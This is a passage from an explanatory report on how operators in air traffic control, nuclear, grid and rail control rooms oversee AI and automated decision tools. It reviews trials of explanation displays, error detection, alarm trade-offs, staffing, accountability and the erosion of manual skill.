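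The other measures mostly showed small or inconsistent effects. Controllers who altered the advice often changed how far apart the aircraft would pass. In the 68-degree conflict, Italian controllers changed this distance by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice and 1.62 for personal advice. Swedish controllers showed the reverse, with 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal. They also responded faster to personal than to group advice in this conflict. Workload differed significantly in only one of the four sets of runs, where it rose as the advice became less personal. Ratings of understanding differed significantly only in Sweden, and no single pair of conditions accounted for the difference. None of the measures recorded whether the aircraft stayed the required distance apart, so the results don't show how the advice affected safety.

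### What the extra information changed

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more information. They found no significant overall effect of the display on any measure, and the data showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

The explanatory text may have made disagreement easier. A controller who likes to keep aircraft 8 miles apart may accept a line on the screen without calculating how close they will pass. If the text gives the distance as 10.5 miles, the same controller can see that the turn is larger than necessary and reduce it. More information would then make advice more acceptable to controllers who share its aim and less acceptable to the rest, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

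The researchers divided the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. With the fullest display, the closer half in Italy typically left the separation in the 134-degree conflict unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. In Sweden, the closer half changed it by a median of 1.05 miles and the other half by 3.24 miles.

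This pattern is plausible but uncertain, since the groups had only seven or nine members. Seven measures, three displays and four sets of runs also allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer group. That is more than chance would suggest, but the measures overlap, and the researchers chose the split after noticing that controllers' separations fell into two clusters.

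The lack of an overall effect is no more certain. With 18 and 14 controllers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested explanations where controllers probably needed them least, because each conflict involved only two aircraft and each controller saw the same two conflicts repeatedly.

*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the MAHALO project's report published on the EU research website CORDIS, also raises the concern that any proposal can steer the person who reads it. MAHALO always advised turning one of the two aircraft, whereas some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Even good advice can add work, because controllers still have to look at the traffic and devise their own solution, then compare it with the software's.

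### Experts and students

ARTIMATION, another European project, tested 21 people between July and October 2022. It recruited them partly through ENAC, the French civil aviation school, according to CORDIS's *TRANSPARENT ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AND AUTOMATION TO AIR TRAFFIC MANAGEMENT SYSTEMS*. The methods and interviews described in the results paper by Hurter and colleagues show that 11 were experts and 10 were students, though the paper's abstract reverses these numbers. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to start their first posts.

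The advice came from a genetic algorithm, not a learned model. The algorithm starts with many possible sets of routes and scores each by how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller must give. It then combines and alters mainly the best sets, and repeats this process over many rounds.

Participants saw the algorithm's solutions on three displays. The simplest, called a black box, showed only the new routes and the instructions to give. A heat map added the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative. It also showed what controllers would have to do if they waited as long as possible before acting. In each test, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied a display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew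 the solution they would use.

All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. Three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The experts found the black box quicker to use and more like their existing tools. Students who liked the heat map said it left them free to work out their own solution.

Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the solution came about. The experts' averages were 4.0 for the black box, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, and the students' were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. For all participants combined, the black box scored significantly higher than the storyboard, even though it contains no information about how the algorithm reached its solution. The ratings can therefore hardly measure knowledge of the algorithm, and more likely reflect how easily people could see that the solution would work.

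Students rated the tools higher than experts did for trust, usability and expected benefit to their work, and agreed with the advice more often. In interviews, experts tended to prefer their own solution unless the computer's was better. Students gave both solutions equal weight and more often began to doubt their own when the two differed. Their greater acceptance may therefore reflect lower confidence in their own judgement rather than better use of the explanations.

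Factors other than experience may also explain the difference. The experts were on average 19 years older, had used other tools for much longer and had received little training on the new ones. Their brain activity suggested that their immediate reactions were more favourable to the storyboard than to the black box, but this result was not statistically significant.

Some of the experts' objections were to the solutions themselves, regardless of how they were displayed. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers sometimes spread small changes over several flights to avoid delaying one too much. The experts were also unsure which criteria the algorithm used. A short briefing on its three criteria might have explained this better than a heat map of the routes it had tried.

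### When controllers want an explanation

Most participants in ARTIMATION said they would need extra time to check advice that came with an explanation. They also warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar screen and that the storyboard could hold a controller's attention for too long. They wanted to call up the tools on demand, and thought the fuller displays were better suited to planning, training and debriefing. Hurter and colleagues recommend giving no explanations when controllers must decide very quickly.

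TAPAS, a project with staff from the Spanish air navigation service ENAIRE, compared two jobs that allow very different amounts of time for decisions. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a three-day trial of a tool for each job. One tool was for flow managers, who look for places where the next day's traffic will exceed capacity. The other was for controllers resolving conflicts within the next ten minutes.

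The flow tool used a learned model that treated every flight as a separate decision-maker. At each ten-minute step of a simulated day, a flight could add up to ten minutes to its delay on the ground. A second model, a decision tree trained to imitate the first, generated post-hoc explanations with arguments for each delay and for the alternative. The flow managers considered these explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to find. They said they would not consult the step-by-step account in daily work, though it could be useful for certification and training.

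The managers wanted to know more about the consequences of a proposal, such as how many flights it would affect, how much delay it would save and how it would affect each sector of airspace. This was partly because the model solved all the overloads together, while the managers were used to dealing with one sector at a time. They could not accept only part of a solution. They also wanted assurance that the model did not favour particular airlines or countries.

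Even when they had a day to spare, they did not need much explanation before letting the system act automatically. They already relied on CASA, a Eurocontrol algorithm that allocates delays. They could not see how it reached its results, but had come to trust it because it solved the overloads.

For the conflict tool, Valle and colleagues left out a separate explanation component because controllers would have little time to read one. A table listed the aircraft, the time to the conflict, how close they would come and how severe the conflict was, with possible instructions ranked by how likely they were to work. Controllers understood it quickly. They wanted it to show only the best solution by default, with others available on request, and to remind them when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They found the tool more useful after the researchers moved it from a second screen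 onto the radar display. Most said more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding.

Cocchioni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from MAHALO. They propose that controllers choose what to see and when, and that showing the intended separation is enough when time is short. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a conflict history that instructors and controllers can replay step by step after an exercise. Its designers consider that much detail essential for validation but an unnecessary burden in routine operations. These views fit EASA's distinction between explanations for operators and explanations for people who examine a system before or after use.

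The belief that explanations slow controllers down is based largely on interviews with them. MAHALO timed controllers' responses and found that the display had no significant effect on response times, but its simulator did not reproduce a busy shift. Controllers sent instructions by datalink without talking to pilots, and the traffic stopped while they filled in ratings. ARTIMATION presented one conflict at a time and gave people at least 30 seconds to study it. TAPAS had simulated pilots on the radio but left out the planning controller who normally assists. None of these trials can show how much an explanation would delay a controller handling several problems at once, or whether the delay would shrink after months of use.

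### Explanations that reveal poor advice

Controllers can also use an explanation to decide that a system is not good enough. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers watched two computer agents run a simulated sector and said aloud what they thought. Hawk follows rules and decides only the next instruction, while Falcon optimises complete plans for several aircraft together.

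For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that the agent had identified as relevant. With Falcon, it also showed the planned routes. The researchers chose this information after talking with controllers, because controllers work by asking which aircraft matter and what the plan is.

The highlighting let the controllers diagnose a mistake by Hawk. It had marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 miles, and the controllers dismissed the danger as "basically nothing". They were also puzzled that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Falcon's plans gave them more to judge, but one controller said "it is a lot to interpret".

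The controllers' trust fell when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust if its work falls below their professional standards. Their short account includes selected comments but does not give the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how common these views were. The controllers were also only watching, and someone who had to act on the advice would have had less time to notice an unnecessary heading.

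### Accepting advice without understanding it

In both MUFASA and MAHALO, controllers were more willing to accept advice that resembled their own practice. The extra information in MAHALO had no reliable effect, and ARTIMATION's experts preferred to do without such information. For simple conflicts, similarity probably does more than explanation to make advice acceptable, but it is unclear whether this extends to complex traffic. ARTIMATION's participants saw little use for advice about two aircraft but thought it could help with three or more. Even with three or more, they preferred the black box because the fuller displays took longer to read.

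Acceptance is a poor measure of understanding in all of these studies. A controller who accepts a disguised recording of their own solution has learned nothing about the software. In TAPAS, controllers tended to accept instructions they disagreed with if the instructions solved the conflict. CORDIS quotes a member of the project describing user acceptance as "impressive", which may be true but doesn't show that anyone understood the model. In MAHALO, Italian controllers could change the advice but had no button to reject it. The researchers added one only in Sweden. In Project Bluebird, by contrast, controllers found Hawk easy to follow and criticised it in detail.

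Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from MAHALO that controllers do not need transparency if the system is "doing the right thing". That may describe how controllers felt, but at work they do not know in advance whether it is. MAHALO's advice differed mainly in style and efficiency, and the experiment did not compare sound advice with dangerous advice, so it could not show whether the diagram or the text would help a controller reject a bad proposal. The project's own report acknowledges that a good explanation should lower acceptance when the algorithm is poor.

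A model that personalises its advice by imitating a controller may overlook the same things the controller habitually does, such as a third aircraft that a turn will affect later. The controller would then find the proposal familiar and have little reason to check it. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that such systems look for the best solution first, adjust it to personal preferences where that is safe, and explain any departure from what the controller would do.

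Only TAPAS deliberately included failures. In some runs where the conflict tool acted automatically, the researchers made it malfunction, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained professionals who were still in practice. The controllers worried that after years of mostly watching, they might no longer have the skill to take over in complex traffic.

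## How operators notice that a model is wrong

Controllers in the TAPAS trial noticed every malfunction, but they could check the tool's actions against a radar screen they knew well. The pump analyst has less evidence of an error, because a wrong anomaly score looks just like a correct one. To correct a score, someone must first suspect that it is wrong, confirm the error and find its cause.

### From a doubt to a repaired model

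Adelard divides this process into steps that each need different information. Suppose the model has given a cooling pump a low score for weeks, but a technician walking past thinks the pump sounds rough. The first step is problem detection, the concern that "something may be wrong". For this, the technician needs information from outside the model, here the noise and a memory of how the pump used to sound. This step depends greatly on experience. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel it necessary, even if an investigation then finds no fault.

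The technician has to know who can investigate, and tell that person. In the next step, error detection, an analyst measures the pump with a handheld meter, finds strong vibration and concludes that the score is wrong. A display of Shapley values would have been little help so far. It would have correctly shown that the score was low because the vibration reading was low, but it could not have shown that the reading was wrong.

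The next step, error explanation, is to locate the error and identify its causes. The analyst needs the model's past inputs and outputs and a list of recent changes to the system. Adelard therefore wants AI systems to keep logs and let users trace a result to the data behind it. Here, the log shows exactly the same vibration value for 19 days. The sensor had lost its connection, and the plant's database kept repeating the last reading.

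Error control means preventing further harm from an error while the fault remains in the system. The plant could ignore this pump's scores and inspect it by hand, which requires authority and a fallback more than information. Adelard lists control after explanation, but the analyst could act before anyone has explained the error, as soon as the handheld meter showed strong vibration, and should do so if the bearing may be failing.

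The last step is to correct the problem so that the same error does not happen again. The plant could set its database to mark missing readings, and the supplier could retrain the model to recognise them. Both changes require a record detailed enough to reproduce the error.

Some errors never start this process because they have no observable symptoms. Adelard's example is a wrong but highly plausible output. If the pump is wearing out quietly and its score is low, nothing on the console gives the operator a reason to question it. A model that has learned the wrong cue can be just as hard to catch, because it makes the same mistake every time and so appears consistent. A confidence figure beside the score does not solve the problem. Adelard calls such figures an approximation at best and warns against reading them as probabilities.

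Automation can also hide symptoms that operators would otherwise see. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among "systemic" failures, in which the automation may work as designed. For example, a controller that keeps a tank's level constant will add water if the tank leaks, so the level looks normal while the leak grows. Skraaning's group at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, set up a compact reactor simulator to test individual operators on failures of this type.

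### What it costs to dismiss an alarm

Most of the alarms an analyst sees can be false even if the model is good. In an invented plant, one check in 1,000 involves a pump with a real fault. The model catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of checks of healthy pumps. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the model catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 1,998 false alarms, so only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are real.

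Now suppose the plant adds explanations, and they lead analysts to dismiss 80 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the true ones.

| In 100,000 checks | Analysts follow up every alarm | Analysts dismiss some after reading explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults followed up | 95 | 85.5 |
| False alarms followed up | 1,998 | about 400 |
| Share of followed-up alarms that are real | 4.5% | 17.6% |
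| Share of real faults missed | 5% | 14.5% |

The analysts have less than a quarter as many alarms to investigate, and each is almost four times as likely to be real. But the plant misses nearly three times as many faults, one more for about every 168 needless investigations it avoids. That may be a good trade for a pump with a spare and a terrible one for a pump that cools a reactor after shutdown.

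How much the remaining alarms improve depends on how well the explanations separate true alarms from false ones. In terms of odds, the number of real alarms for each false one:

odds after = odds before × (share of true alarms kept ÷ share of false alarms kept)

= (95 ÷ 1,998) × (0.90 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.214

Odds of 0.214 to 1 are a probability of 17.6 per cent. If analysts kept the same share of true and false alarms, the ratio of the two shares would be 1 and the remaining alarms would be no more reliable than before, however persuasive the explanations were. Explaining alarms also cannot reveal the five faults that did not trigger one.

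### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In the example, analysts keep true alarms 4.5 times as often as false ones. Recent experiments suggest that explanations rarely help people tell good advice from bad this well.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations improved people's use of AI advice overall. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The overall improvement therefore seems to come from people following correct advice more often. Splitting the displayed advice into a separate judgement for each type of data made people correct wrong advice less often.

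*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, 76.7 per cent of responses switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and the person had been wrong, and 73.3 per cent switched when the AI was wrong. The ratio of these figures is about 1.05. If analysts sorted pump alarms no better than that, the share of real alarms would rise only from 4.5 to 4.7 per cent.

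Experience helped somewhat. Across all types of explanation, the AI misled experienced users in 32.3 per cent of cases and inexperienced users in 40.2 per cent. But experienced users had particular trouble with bar-chart explanations, which misled them in 59.0 per cent of cases. A plant that tests a display only on novices, or only on its data scientists, could easily choose the wrong format for its analysts.

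*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reviews research in which most people who saw a correct output with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the output. They became more suspicious when a visual explanation and a written one contradicted each other. Two explanations from independent sources might therefore be more useful than one polished explanation. But explanation methods often disagree, as noted earlier, so some of this suspicion would probably be misplaced.

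*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people believe plausible text without examining its logic, and proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The user may then read them more critically and be less likely to reject good advice. A control room that tried this would need to measure operators' trust during a shift, and would withhold these explanations from the operators most likely to accept a wrong output.

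Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had people manage simulated uninhabited vehicles with automated advice. Participants accepted or rejected advice more accurately when they had more information about the automation, but not when they had information about its confidence. The researchers also note that transparency can bias people towards agreement. Transparency may have helped here because some information lets people check the advice for themselves, while a fluent paragraph mainly gives them reasons to accept it.

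In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. Explanations made no significant difference. These findings concern overall performance, so they could hide benefits in particular tasks.

These experiments also measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an output, fail to check it and follow it anyway. Two of the explanation studies it reviews measured only reliance. If analysts in a control room accept too many wrong outputs, the plant's managers need to know which of the three is the problem. Better displays might make analysts more sceptical, but those who already have doubts may need a handheld meter to check the output.

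### Licensed operators in simulators

Volunteers in experiments usually have less training than licensed reactor operators and face less serious consequences for mistakes. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant.

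In the first two experiments, displays showed what local automation was doing, such as the controllers and protections of individual components and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The results appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. In the third experiment, a software agent took over the steps of operating procedures, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits seen earlier did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in assuming that transparency also improves performance with such agents.

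Several things changed between the experiments, so it is hard to say why the third one failed. A display of a valve's interlock also shows the crew something about the valve, which they need to know anyway, while a display of a software agent is one more thing to watch. Neither type of automation was a learned model.

Research on agents elsewhere is also inconclusive. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the 737 MAX and also tests of the leading design framework, which the US military developed for displays that show what an agent is doing. Task performance improved in some experiments but not others. Effects on workload were mostly insignificant, and effects on situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what will probably happen next) were rare and weak. Designers had also interpreted the framework's levels differently, so experiments that supposedly tested the same level showed people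 different information.

A related worry is that the more work automation does, the worse people cope when it fails. This idea is called the lumberjack model, because a taller tree falls harder, and a meta-analysis supported it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, later tested it with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and found no such effect. Critics replied that the study may have been too small to detect one and had not measured situation awareness properly. The disagreement is hard to settle because licensed crews are scarce, so experiments with them are usually small.

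A study of ship navigators gave clearer results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload. But the navigators' task was to interpret a display, which is easier than catching an error while steering a ship.

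For operators, choosing when to hand a task to automation may matter more than seeing how the automation works. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, tested this with 24 qualified aviators. When they chose the timing themselves, their reliance matched the automation's performance better, and they spent less time needlessly watching it. Transparency alone did not significantly increase their trust. A review for the NRC found limited evidence that adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as conditions change, helps operators recognise failures and recover from them.

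### Grid and rail control rooms

AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, has studied GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room. The tool, at the Dutch grid company TenneT, identifies lines that may become overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to relieve them, such as switching connections at a substation. It presents several strategies, with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes this as full human control.

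*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, though four operators needed help with some, and the average success score was 90 out of 100. The trust score was a moderate 69.2. Three operators then did some freer tasks and gave the tool a usability score of 91.7 and a workload score of zero.

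The researchers had picked two of these three for their excellent results in the first session, and nobody was dealing with an emergency at the time. More importantly, the tool never gave poor advice in the test, so the study shows that operators could use GridOptions, but not that they would notice if it was wrong. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this next. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, by September 2025 AI4REALNET had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, simulated failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring trust and workload. The report gives no results from operators.

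Offering several options may still help prevent over-reliance. An operator has to think about the grid to compare three strategies, but can accept a single recommendation without doing so. The comparison only helps if at least one option is sound, and an error in the load forecast could make all of them unsound.

Railway automation has moved work between people as well as from people to machines. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) examined trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision. A desk study based on Swedish operations found that drivers would be more exposed to boredom, fatigue and having too little to do. In a simulation of the Dutch line between Hoofddorp and Weesp, with drivers and traffic controllers in separate rooms, the controllers' workload rose because information from the automated trains did not fit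 their existing traffic management system and procedures. People may miss an error when they have too much or too little to do, so the railway has to look at both the driver's and the controller's jobs.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a tool that recommends, for instance, which of two delayed trains should go first. DB InfraGO, a German rail infrastructure company, has to treat all train operators equally. It rejected machine learning in favour of another method because it would be hard to explain why a machine-learning model favoured a certain solution or to prove that the solution was the best one.

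The tool instead uses mathematical optimisation to minimise total delay under stated rules. It has 60 seconds to find a plan, and it uses a plan only if it is provably within 10 per cent of the best possible one. A learned model supplies hints that speed up the search, but the optimiser can ignore them. Dispatchers can rely on the 10 per cent guarantee without understanding the search, but the guarantee would not reveal that a track was blocked if the data listed it as open.

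### Why people keep doubts to themselves

Operators who suspect an error may still say nothing, often because they lack time. Suppose the invented plant makes 1,000 checks a day. The model raises about 21 alarms, of which on average about one is real. Each takes half an hour to investigate, so investigating them all takes more than ten hours, and a single analyst on an eight-hour shift can investigate only 16. If the analyst picks them at random, the plant misses about 27 per cent of real faults. It would miss 14.5 per cent with the explanations, or 5 per cent with a second analyst instead. So for an understaffed plant, even explanations that wrongly dismiss some true alarms could be an improvement, provided people can read them quickly.

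*Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) describes staffing policy for the next generation of small reactors as an open question. Staffing plans for these reactors need to include the time people spend questioning the automation, because a crew large enough to watch the screens may be too small to investigate what it sees.

Production pressure also discourages doubt. If the analyst stopped the pump at every alarm, there would be 21 needless stops for each justified one. A manager who asks for a written justification after every needless stop would soon teach the analyst to wait. The analyst might then get used to explaining alarms away, and a tool that supplies a plausible reason for each alarm would make this easier. Pressure can also lead staff to defer to the model. If the plant praises them for following it, an analyst who thinks a low score is wrong has to justify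 both overruling the model and interrupting production.

The effort needed to disagree with a recommendation depends partly on the tool's design, as DB InfraGO's tool illustrates. At present, a dispatcher reads a recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main system, and telephones the person who sets the signals. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially when many conflicts arise at once. In the planned version, the dispatcher accepts a recommendation with a click, the signal setter then accepts or rejects it, and they need to talk only if they disagree.

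This will probably make good advice much easier to use, but dispatchers will then need to make a phone call to disagree with the tool rather than to agree with it. Under stress, they now find it easiest to ignore the tool, whereas in future they will find it easiest to accept its recommendations. The signal setter would still provide a second check, but may hesitate to reject a plan that the dispatcher has already approved. The current tool lets dispatchers record doubts easily through anonymous thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, but this feedback does not stop a train, and nobody can ask the person who gave it what they saw.

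Whether operators notice that a model is wrong depends heavily on their colleagues. The NRC treats teamwork as one of five functions that can fail in a control room, alongside noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an ethnographic study of British air traffic control, found that informally sharing knowledge about tools' limits mattered as much as formal training. Adelard adds that an organisation's attitude to AI can affect how operators act on their concerns. If managers have presented the model as more reliable than its users, a technician who thinks a pump sounds rough may not mention it.

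### Whether the operator is there to take the blame

Adelard warns that a person in the loop may serve as a "liability sink". This is partly an accusation about motive, which is difficult to prove. It is easier to ask whether an arrangement has that effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives three conditions for meaningful human control: people must understand the system's decisions, be able to intervene effectively, and be answerable in a way that others can trace. If an organisation meets only the third condition, it has someone to blame but no effective oversight.

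In the invented plant, analysts could be blamed for failures that the plant accepted. Five of every 100 faults never raise an alarm. The analyst cannot have overlooked these, and whoever accepted a model with that miss rate is responsible. Analysts dismiss about another ten after reading an explanation. An investigator looking at one of these would find a true alarm and a named person who closed it, which looks like human error. But if the plant knew from testing that its explanations lead people to dismiss one true alarm in ten, it accepted that result when it installed them. The analyst would then deserve blame only for something more, such as ignoring a handheld reading.

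Adelard distinguishes role, moral, legal and causal responsibility. In these terms, the analyst's decision was one cause of the missed fault but not necessarily a moral failing. Adelard also recommends documenting people's responsibilities before a system goes into use.

There is some evidence that people look first to the human when assigning responsibility. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI assistant corrected a human academic adviser. People still seemed to hold the adviser responsible, but the researchers inferred this from trust ratings and did not ask anyone who was responsible. The AI's corrections were also always right, and people might judge differently if the AI had misled a competent adviser.

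Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". The pump example suggests that there can, up to a point, because the technician knew nothing about the model but knew how a healthy pump sounds. Operators who understand the plant and have evidence that does not come from the model can notice errors that they would miss if they understood only the model. Operators who understand neither have no basis for judging whether the model is wrong.

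Bye expects round-the-clock safety operations always to need people, because designers' assumptions will sometimes turn out wrong and rare events that nobody foresaw will keep happening. People can also use information the model never receives, such as a repair made the day before.

Oversight is worth having even when operators miss many of a model's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw no explanations overrode wrong advice 40 per cent of the time. A plant could reasonably claim that rate in its safety case if tests with its own operators supported it, but it could not claim that operators catch nearly every error.

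The charge that operators are liability sinks is most convincing where decisions are fast. Adelard doubts that a person can usefully approve each decision in a system built for rapid action, and expects oversight of highly autonomous systems to consist largely of log reviews and periodic audits. These can improve the system over time, but they cannot stop an error as it happens. If the safety case still names the operator as the safeguard against such errors, the operator is a liability sink, even if everyone involved meant well.

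Bye argues that a company that wants human oversight has to design the operator's role from the start, then test it repeatedly with users. One test would be to feed known errors into a simulator and count how many the operators catch in the time they would have on the job. Bye also suggests what he calls a wild idea: language models could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. That might work in a simulator. In a live control room, where the system's accidental errors are already hard to notice, a tired operator might act on the deliberately bad advice.

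## Training operators to work with models they cannot inspect

Simulator tests are routine in aviation and nuclear power. European airline pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator. American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Before they qualify, pilots and operators learn how each system works, study its procedures and rehearse faults with an instructor.

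This training assumes that somebody can describe in advance how the equipment behaves. In the classroom, a reactor operator learns which combination of signals will trip a pump, and a procedure pairs that symptom with an action. In the simulator, the instructor selects a fault, the software reproduces its effects, and an examiner compares the crew's response with the procedure.

A learned model has no such list of conditions to teach. Instructors cannot invent realistic errors for it either, because nobody knows exactly which inputs cause them. The simulator would have to run the actual model, which might behave differently there because simulated signals are often cleaner than real ones. Replaying recorded plant data avoids this problem, but a recording cannot respond to the trainee, so if the trainee stops a pump, the data will still show it running.

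### General knowledge and knowledge of one model

Adelard lists six competences for people who use AI in nuclear operations. Digital literacy is the ability to use modern technology and deal with its problems, and computational literacy is knowledge of basics such as algorithms and hardware. AI and data literacy covers how models work and fail, and how good their data are. Linguistic literacy matters mostly for language models, which can misinterpret ambiguous wording. Ethical literacy concerns questions such as fairness and accountability. The sixth is knowledge of the nuclear task. Adelard says that researchers still need to define the competences and mindset operators require, so the list is a starting point for a syllabus.

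A general course could teach analysts much of what they need, including that models often fail on unfamiliar data, and it may be enough to meet the AI Act's duty on staff AI literacy. But to know which alerts to doubt, analysts also need training on the specific model they use. They need to know which readings it uses, which errors it made in testing, and what colleagues have noticed since. For example, an analyst might need to know that the plant's pump model is unreliable for an hour after a restart.

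In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA proposes that all staff, including top management, learn basic concepts of AI and its effects on safety, security and human performance. Initial training for each type of licence would also cover AI, with further material on the particular device or working environment. The applicant would identify the new skills people need by comparing the old way of working with what the AI system requires. Trainees would then have theoretical and practical lessons, followed by mentoring on the job.

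EASA also wants to adapt crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to communicate, share tasks and use all the help available. The AI version would address misunderstandings about who is doing what, such as a pilot assuming that the system monitors something it does not. If an AI system replaces one of two people who check each other's work, EASA expects the organisation to revise its procedures so that the check remains at least as effective.

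The IAEA asks for training that lets operators monitor both the plant and the AI, and judge when the AI is working properly. They should know what to watch, when to intervene and how to return to manual operation. Operators can't tell a wrong anomaly score from a correct one just by looking at it, so they have to base that judgement mostly on their knowledge of the plant.

### Doing the task without the model

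Adelard's most demanding proposal is that operators should be able, "in a sense", to perform the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Air traffic controllers can do this because they separated aircraft before software advised them. It is harder for an analyst whose model checks hundreds of pumps. But Adelard expects AI to bring the greatest benefits in tasks that are impractical for people and conventional software, and operators cannot fully meet the requirement for those tasks.

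A workable interpretation is that the analyst must be able to assess any single pump, but need not assess as many as the model does. This would let the analyst check an alert, but it would not help with a failing pump that the model has scored as healthy unless something else drew attention to it.

If 12 analysts each spend one shift a month assessing pumps without the model to maintain their skill, the plant uses 144 shifts a year, or about two thirds of a full-time job at 220 shifts. Some of this practice can be useful work if the analyst assesses a pump that needs checking and then looks at the model's score. Comparing the two assessments also shows how well the analyst and the model each perform alone. In an urgent case, the analyst should see the pump data and the score together.

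It is unclear how often people need to practise. The systematic review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway management declines four to six months after training, skill in keyhole surgery after six to eight months, and skill in inserting dialysis catheters after more than a year. The evidence is inconsistent and comes mostly from novices and recent graduates, but it suggests that an annual refresher would come too late for some skills and be unnecessary for others. EASA proposes that applicants assess the risk of skill loss, provide practice in a controlled environment and test people at the end, with stricter requirements at higher levels of AI.

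### Evidence that automation erodes skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automation handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. The accident report listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now advises pilots to fly manually regularly.

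Automation erodes some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with full automation, then by hand, and then by hand from raw instrument readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error, such as straying from the right speed, altitude or course.

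Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots' instrument scanning and manual control stayed strong even if they rarely practised. They did worse at tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building a mental picture of that position was "flat-out intellectual work".

*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. When 126 airline pilots flew a manual instrument approach, their accuracy differed significantly between groups defined by rank and by short-haul or long-haul flying. The researchers concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. This may be compatible with the more reassuring result, because a pilot can fly less precisely without making an operationally significant error. Long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so the effect of automation is hard to separate from the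 effect of flying less often.

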